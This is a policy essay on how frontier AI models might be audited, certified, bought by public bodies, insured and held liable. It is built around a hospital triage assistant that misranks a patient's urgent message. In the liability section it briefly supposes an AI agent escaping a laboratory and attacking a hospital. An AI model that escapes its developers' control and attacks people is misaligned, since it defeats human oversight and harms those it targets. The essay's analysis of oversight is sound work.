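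AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps not many more teams able to audit one, so random assignment would have few options. Gujarat's auditors also had a clear quantity to measure, and repeating an audit of a model is harder than taking a second reading from a chimney. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

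Legislators in California have tried two ways to create a market for auditors. Senate Bill 813, in its original 2025 version, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence. Assembly Bill 1405, from the same year, would regulate AI auditors by setting up a public register and a way to report misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

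The defence in SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. But a patient harmed by a carelessly certified model might have lost her claim against its developer. Under the original bill, the defence depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a developer could have benefited from tests of an old version even if they no longer applied to its current product.

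President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that fails its audit faces no penalty under the accord, though it might get bad publicity if the public hears about the failure. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, could act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance.

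The accord could still bring in audits sooner than a law would. Companies that have agreed to an outside auditor will find it harder to argue that outside auditing is impossible. But an auditor without public authority can do little if the company ignores the findings.

### Using the government's purchasing power

Governments could also refuse to buy unaudited models. Brundage and colleagues want public purchasers to require audits of frontier AI, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. Many European hospitals are public, so such a rule could reach a large share of the market without a new law for every product.

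It would also help small hospitals. A district hospital that asks OpenAI for its governance records will probably not get an answer, but a national health service buying for 200 hospitals might. The tender for the message assistant could ask for an AAL-1 audit of the model, notice of any finding that lapses, and the right to leave the contract if the developer refuses a new audit after a serious incident.

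But the hospital would be buying from the software firm, which can't order the model's developer to open its records to inspection. If no developer agreed, the hospital would have to drop the requirement or do without the product. If only one agreed, the requirement would give that company a temporary monopoly. A purchaser could reduce the problem by announcing the requirement a year or two ahead and accepting less assurance at first.

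Defence ministries have more money than hospitals to spend on auditing models, and more experience of handling secret evidence. If a ministry paid for an audit and let a summary circulate, a hospital using the same model could benefit. But the audit might not cover the hospital's questions, because a ministry will care more about stolen model files than about how the model interprets a patient's swollen calf.

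### What a certificate for AI models might cover

Snabe's blueprint for industrial AI calls for faster certification of AI models. The Commission's announcement, as relayed by StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*, mentions certification but doesn't specify who would certify models, which tests they would face or how long a certificate would be valid. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists "auditability" among the aims of Snabe's separate initiative on AI governance, so audits might supply some of the evidence for a certificate.

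The first decision is what to certify. One option is to certify how a developer runs its company. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for this, and certificates for such management standards normally last three years, with yearly checks. A company could release a dozen models in that time. Those releases would not make the certificate false, because it covers procedures rather than any particular model, but a hospital could easily misread it as approval of the model it uses.

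A certificate for one version of a model would be more useful to the software firm. It could cover how well the developer protects the model's files, how the model responds to hidden instructions, and whether its behaviour stays stable when somebody rewords a request. It would have to name the version and the filters around it, and expire when either changed significantly. A three-year certificate would be nearly meaningless for a model the developer replaces after a few months.

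Certifying a model for medicine in general would overstate what is known about it, because its performance depends on the product built around it. If a hospital used the model in an assistant for patients who had just had surgery, somebody would still have to test that assistant on their messages.

The AI Office, private auditors or notified bodies could certify AI models. The AI Office has legal powers but very few staff. Private auditors could grow faster but need independent funding. Notified bodies know how to assess products, but manufacturers pay them, and checking a company's procedures may not reveal what it is selling. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The women with PIP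 implants had to spend years in court to find out where they stood, so a law on AI certificates should settle beforehand whether patients can sue the certifier.

A model certificate could save device makers some work. Suppose 200 medical products run on one model, and assessors spend 30 working days per product examining it. That comes to 6,000 days. If one certifier instead spent 600 days on the model, and each assessor needed five days to check that the certificate fitted the product, the total would be

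600 + (200 × 5) = 1,600 days.

The numbers are invented, and the saving shrinks if the certifier has to repeat its work for every new version. At 600 days a version, the advantage would disappear after about eight versions. Repeat checks should take less work than the first one, but a certification scheme that starts from scratch each time could be slower than the present system.

The 25 days saved on each product would also shorten a European device assessment only slightly, since one commonly takes 13 to 18 months. The notified body would still examine the software firm's clinical evidence, instructions to nurses and monitoring plan. Snabe's proposal could therefore make a noticeable difference across the industry, but a single hospital could still wait almost as long as before. Britain's proposed master file for models could save some of the same work without requiring anyone to decide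 whether the model passes.

### What the software firm and the hospital receive

The software firm can get some information without waiting for a certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it up-to-date documentation that explains its capabilities and limitations. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the form and size of its inputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

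For the message assistant, this would show how long a patient's message can be and whether the developer forbids medical uses. It probably wouldn't show how often the model misses a symptom in the last line of a message, because the developer may never have measured that and the Act does not require a test for each possible product. The firm has to measure this itself and report the result in its instructions to the hospital.

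A useful instruction would be specific. The firm might write that it tested the assistant on messages from adults recovering from surgery, that the assistant put 380 of 400 urgent messages near the top of the queue, and that nobody has tested it on children or on messages in Turkish. A hospital with many Turkish-speaking patients would then know to check Turkish messages first. If the hospital receives only the developer's general description of the model, it may assume that somebody else has done that test.

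American hospitals have had voluntary guidance on such checks since September 2025. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI organised it around seven elements:

- rules for AI and people responsible for them
- privacy, and telling patients about AI
- data security
- monitoring of quality after a product is in use
- confidential reporting of safety events
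- checks for risk and bias
- training for staff

The Joint Commission's AI guidance recommends that hospitals find out what a supplier tested and then monitor how the product performs on their own patients. The commission has some influence because hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they qualify for payments from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. But a hospital does not lose its accreditation just for ignoring the AI guidance.

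If a small hospital uses twelve AI products and each takes five hours a month to monitor, the work takes 60 hours a month, or about 40% of one full-time job, before anyone investigates a problem. A large hospital system can share this work among its sites, but a hospital with two people in IT will probably monitor the products that worry it most and neglect the others. Accreditors could ask less of small hospitals, but patients there need just as much protection. Pooling their monitoring would ease the burden on small hospitals, and they need to do it anyway to spot a rise in errors. Suppliers could also help by providing their test results in a common format.

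The coalition has also faced doubts about its independence. It once planned a network of laboratories to test medical AI, and in 2024 some Republican members of Congress questioned whether bodies linked to technology companies and big hospital systems should judge products that might compete with their own. A hospital avoids that conflict when it vets products itself, an advantage that people tend to overlook because of the cost.

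### One injury and four possible defendants

At six in the evening, the assistant ranks the patient's message about her swollen calf as routine. The nurse reads it at eight the next morning. By then, part of the clot has reached the patient's lungs. She survives with lasting damage. Suppose her losses come to €400,000.

In the EU, her claims against the nurse and the hospital depend mainly on national law. The nurse probably wasn't careless if she followed the hospital's procedure and had no reason to open the message. The patient has a stronger case against the hospital. She could argue that it should have had somebody read every message that evening, or that it ignored the software firm's warnings about doubtful cases. In most countries she would have to show that somebody was at fault. Sweden and Denmark have schemes that compensate many avoidable medical injuries without proof of fault,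 so a patient there may be paid long before anyone works out what the model did.

Her claim against the software firm is different. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software, even if customers reach it over a network. The patient need not prove that the firm was careless. She has to prove three things:

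1. She suffered an injury that the directive covers.
2. The assistant was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.
3. The defect caused the injury.

The second step is hard because both sides would have an argument. The firm could say that the product was safe and the result unlucky if it had disclosed that the assistant seriously misranks one message in a thousand, and if nurses reading messages in order of arrival had left a larger number of urgent patients waiting. The patient could answer that a product sold for finding urgent messages should recognise the urgency of a swollen calf ten days after a knee replacement. To establish causation, the hospital's records would have to show when the nurse would have reached the message without the assistant, and a doctor would have to say whether treatment at that point would have prevented the damage.

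The directive helps her get the evidence. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence such as logs and test results. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions. A certificate might help, but it would not end the case.

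The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, because the directive's definition of a component is broad enough to include a digital service that the product needs to work. But the developer has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the software firm's instructions. The developer would argue that the firm told the model to judge messages by their first request, while the firm would argue that it gave clear instructions and the model did not follow them. Someone could run the same message through the same version a few hundred times to see how often it went wrong, unless the developer had retired that version.

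If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and their contract can't limit what either owes her. The companies then have to settle their shares between themselves, and the contract may matter more than who made the mistake. Suppose the firm paid the developer €60,000 in the past year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. Even if a court found the model wholly to blame, the firm could recover only €60,000 from the developer after paying the patient, and would bear the other €340,000.

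American law offers the same defendants but divides the problem differently:

| Defendant | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Fault under national law; the employer often pays | Professional negligence; the employer usually answers for it |
| Hospital | Mainly fault under national law | Employees' negligence and, in many states, its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring products |
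| Software firm | Liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness | State law; courts disagree on when software is a product |
| Model developer | Liable for a defective component, with a defence if the product's maker caused the defect | Harder to reach unless the model itself was defective or the developer helped to integrate it |

The patient's lawyers can demand internal documents before trial, which gives her some of what the directive gives European patients. They would also ask whether the hospital followed the Joint Commission guidance and its own AI policy. A hospital that neglects an ambitious policy may look worse in court than one that promised less, which could discourage small hospitals from setting high standards for themselves.

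Courts used to be reluctant to treat software as a product, but this has begun to change. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company sued by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide. The early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. The type of FDA review also matters, because a stricter review can leave an injured patient with fewer people to sue. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval, the strictest route, blocks many claims under state law, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. The effect of De Novo classification, the assistant's probable route, is less settled.

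In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care in design or gave inadequate warnings. A hospital or software firm that substantially changed a system could take on the developer's liability. Patients would no longer have to argue over whether software is a product, but the parties in the calf case would still argue over whose instructions caused the mistake.

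In 2025 the EU dropped its proposal for separate rules on fault in AI cases. Some developers welcomed this, since product liability already applies. But the decision leaves a gap for harm that does not come through a product the victim or her hospital was using, such as an attack by an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory. A hospital attacked this way would have to rely mostly on national law to pursue a company that might be on another continent.

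### When insurers leave AI out

A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI claims from general business policies by using standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American insurance industry. Several large insurers have also asked American regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. The software firm is still liable when its policy has such an exclusion, so a firm with fifteen employees has to find €400,000 itself and may go bankrupt before the patient receives it.

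Insurers worry partly because so many products share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals, and each has a 2% chance per year of a €400,000 claim. If the claims arise independently, it can expect about four a year, costing €1.6 million. Now suppose that the claims come from a fault in the shared model that strikes all the hospitals together once in fifty years. The average cost is still €1.6 million a year, but when the fault strikes, the insurer owes

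200 × €400,000 = €80 million.

An insurer would need far more money in reserve for the second case. It would also want to know which of its customers use the same model, but many hospitals could not say which model they use.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions that insurers request, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. Requiring cover could make insurers useful inspectors. An insurer that stands to lose €80 million has a better reason to read an audit critically than a developer that wants to sell the model. It could charge less for a model with an AAL-2 audit, or refuse cover if findings had lapsed. But it will care most about claims it might have to pay, and may neglect harms that are hard to trace to a company.

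### Old evidence and dependent auditors

The instruments cope very differently with a changed model and an auditor who needs the developer's money:

| Instrument | If the model changes | If the auditor depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose it | Findings lapse, but somebody must tell the users | Disclosure and waiting periods help; payment from a shared fund might help more |
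| White House Accord | Nothing in law makes a company withdraw an old finding | Nothing in law prevents it |
| Model certificate | Useful only if tied to a version and its filters | Depends on who chooses and pays the certifier |
| Documentation under the AI Act | The developer must update it | The developer writes it, so it was never independent |
| Hospital's own checks | The hospital must repeat them | No conflict with the developer, but small hospitals may not be able to afford them |
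| Liability | The court can look at the version that caused the injury, if anyone kept it | The patient can bring her own expert and demand evidence |

Lawsuits do well on both counts, but they come too late to protect the person who was hurt, and they work badly when thousands of people each lose a little. Audits can come earlier, although they are only as good as the auditor's access and independence. A sensible purchaser would want both, and a rule that developers keep each version of a model available to courts for several years after retiring it.

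### Do audited models cause fewer incidents?

None of this shows that audits make models safer. Comparing audited developers with unaudited ones would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to invite auditors in. Audited companies may also report more incidents because somebody is looking for them. Researchers should therefore count incidents that outsiders noticed, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, separately from those that developers reported themselves.

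Frontier developers are also too few to show quickly whether audits reduce serious incidents. Suppose an unaudited developer has an average of one serious incident every two years, and audits halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 94 developer-years of data from each group. With ten audited developers and ten unaudited ones, that would take more than nine years, by which time both the models and the audits would be very different.

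Testing the auditors would be faster. With a developer's cooperation, a public body could plant 20 known faults, such as an open internet connection in a test environment or a missing record of an incident, and count how many each auditor found. If auditors paid from a shared fund found 16 and auditors chosen by the developer found eight, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Governments would then know which auditors to hire, though they would still have to find out whether developers repaired the faults.

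Hospitals could find out sooner whether auditing models reduces serious mistakes in the products built on them, a narrower question, because there are many more products than developers. A health service could require audits of the models behind half its new AI products, chosen by lottery, and have clinicians review a sample of results from all the products without knowing which models had been audited. The lottery would have to select models, not individual products, since auditing a model affects every product built on it. If the products on audited models made no fewer serious mistakes, the health service would do better to spend the money on testing products, though audits might still be worthwhile for dangers that wouldn't show up in hospitals.
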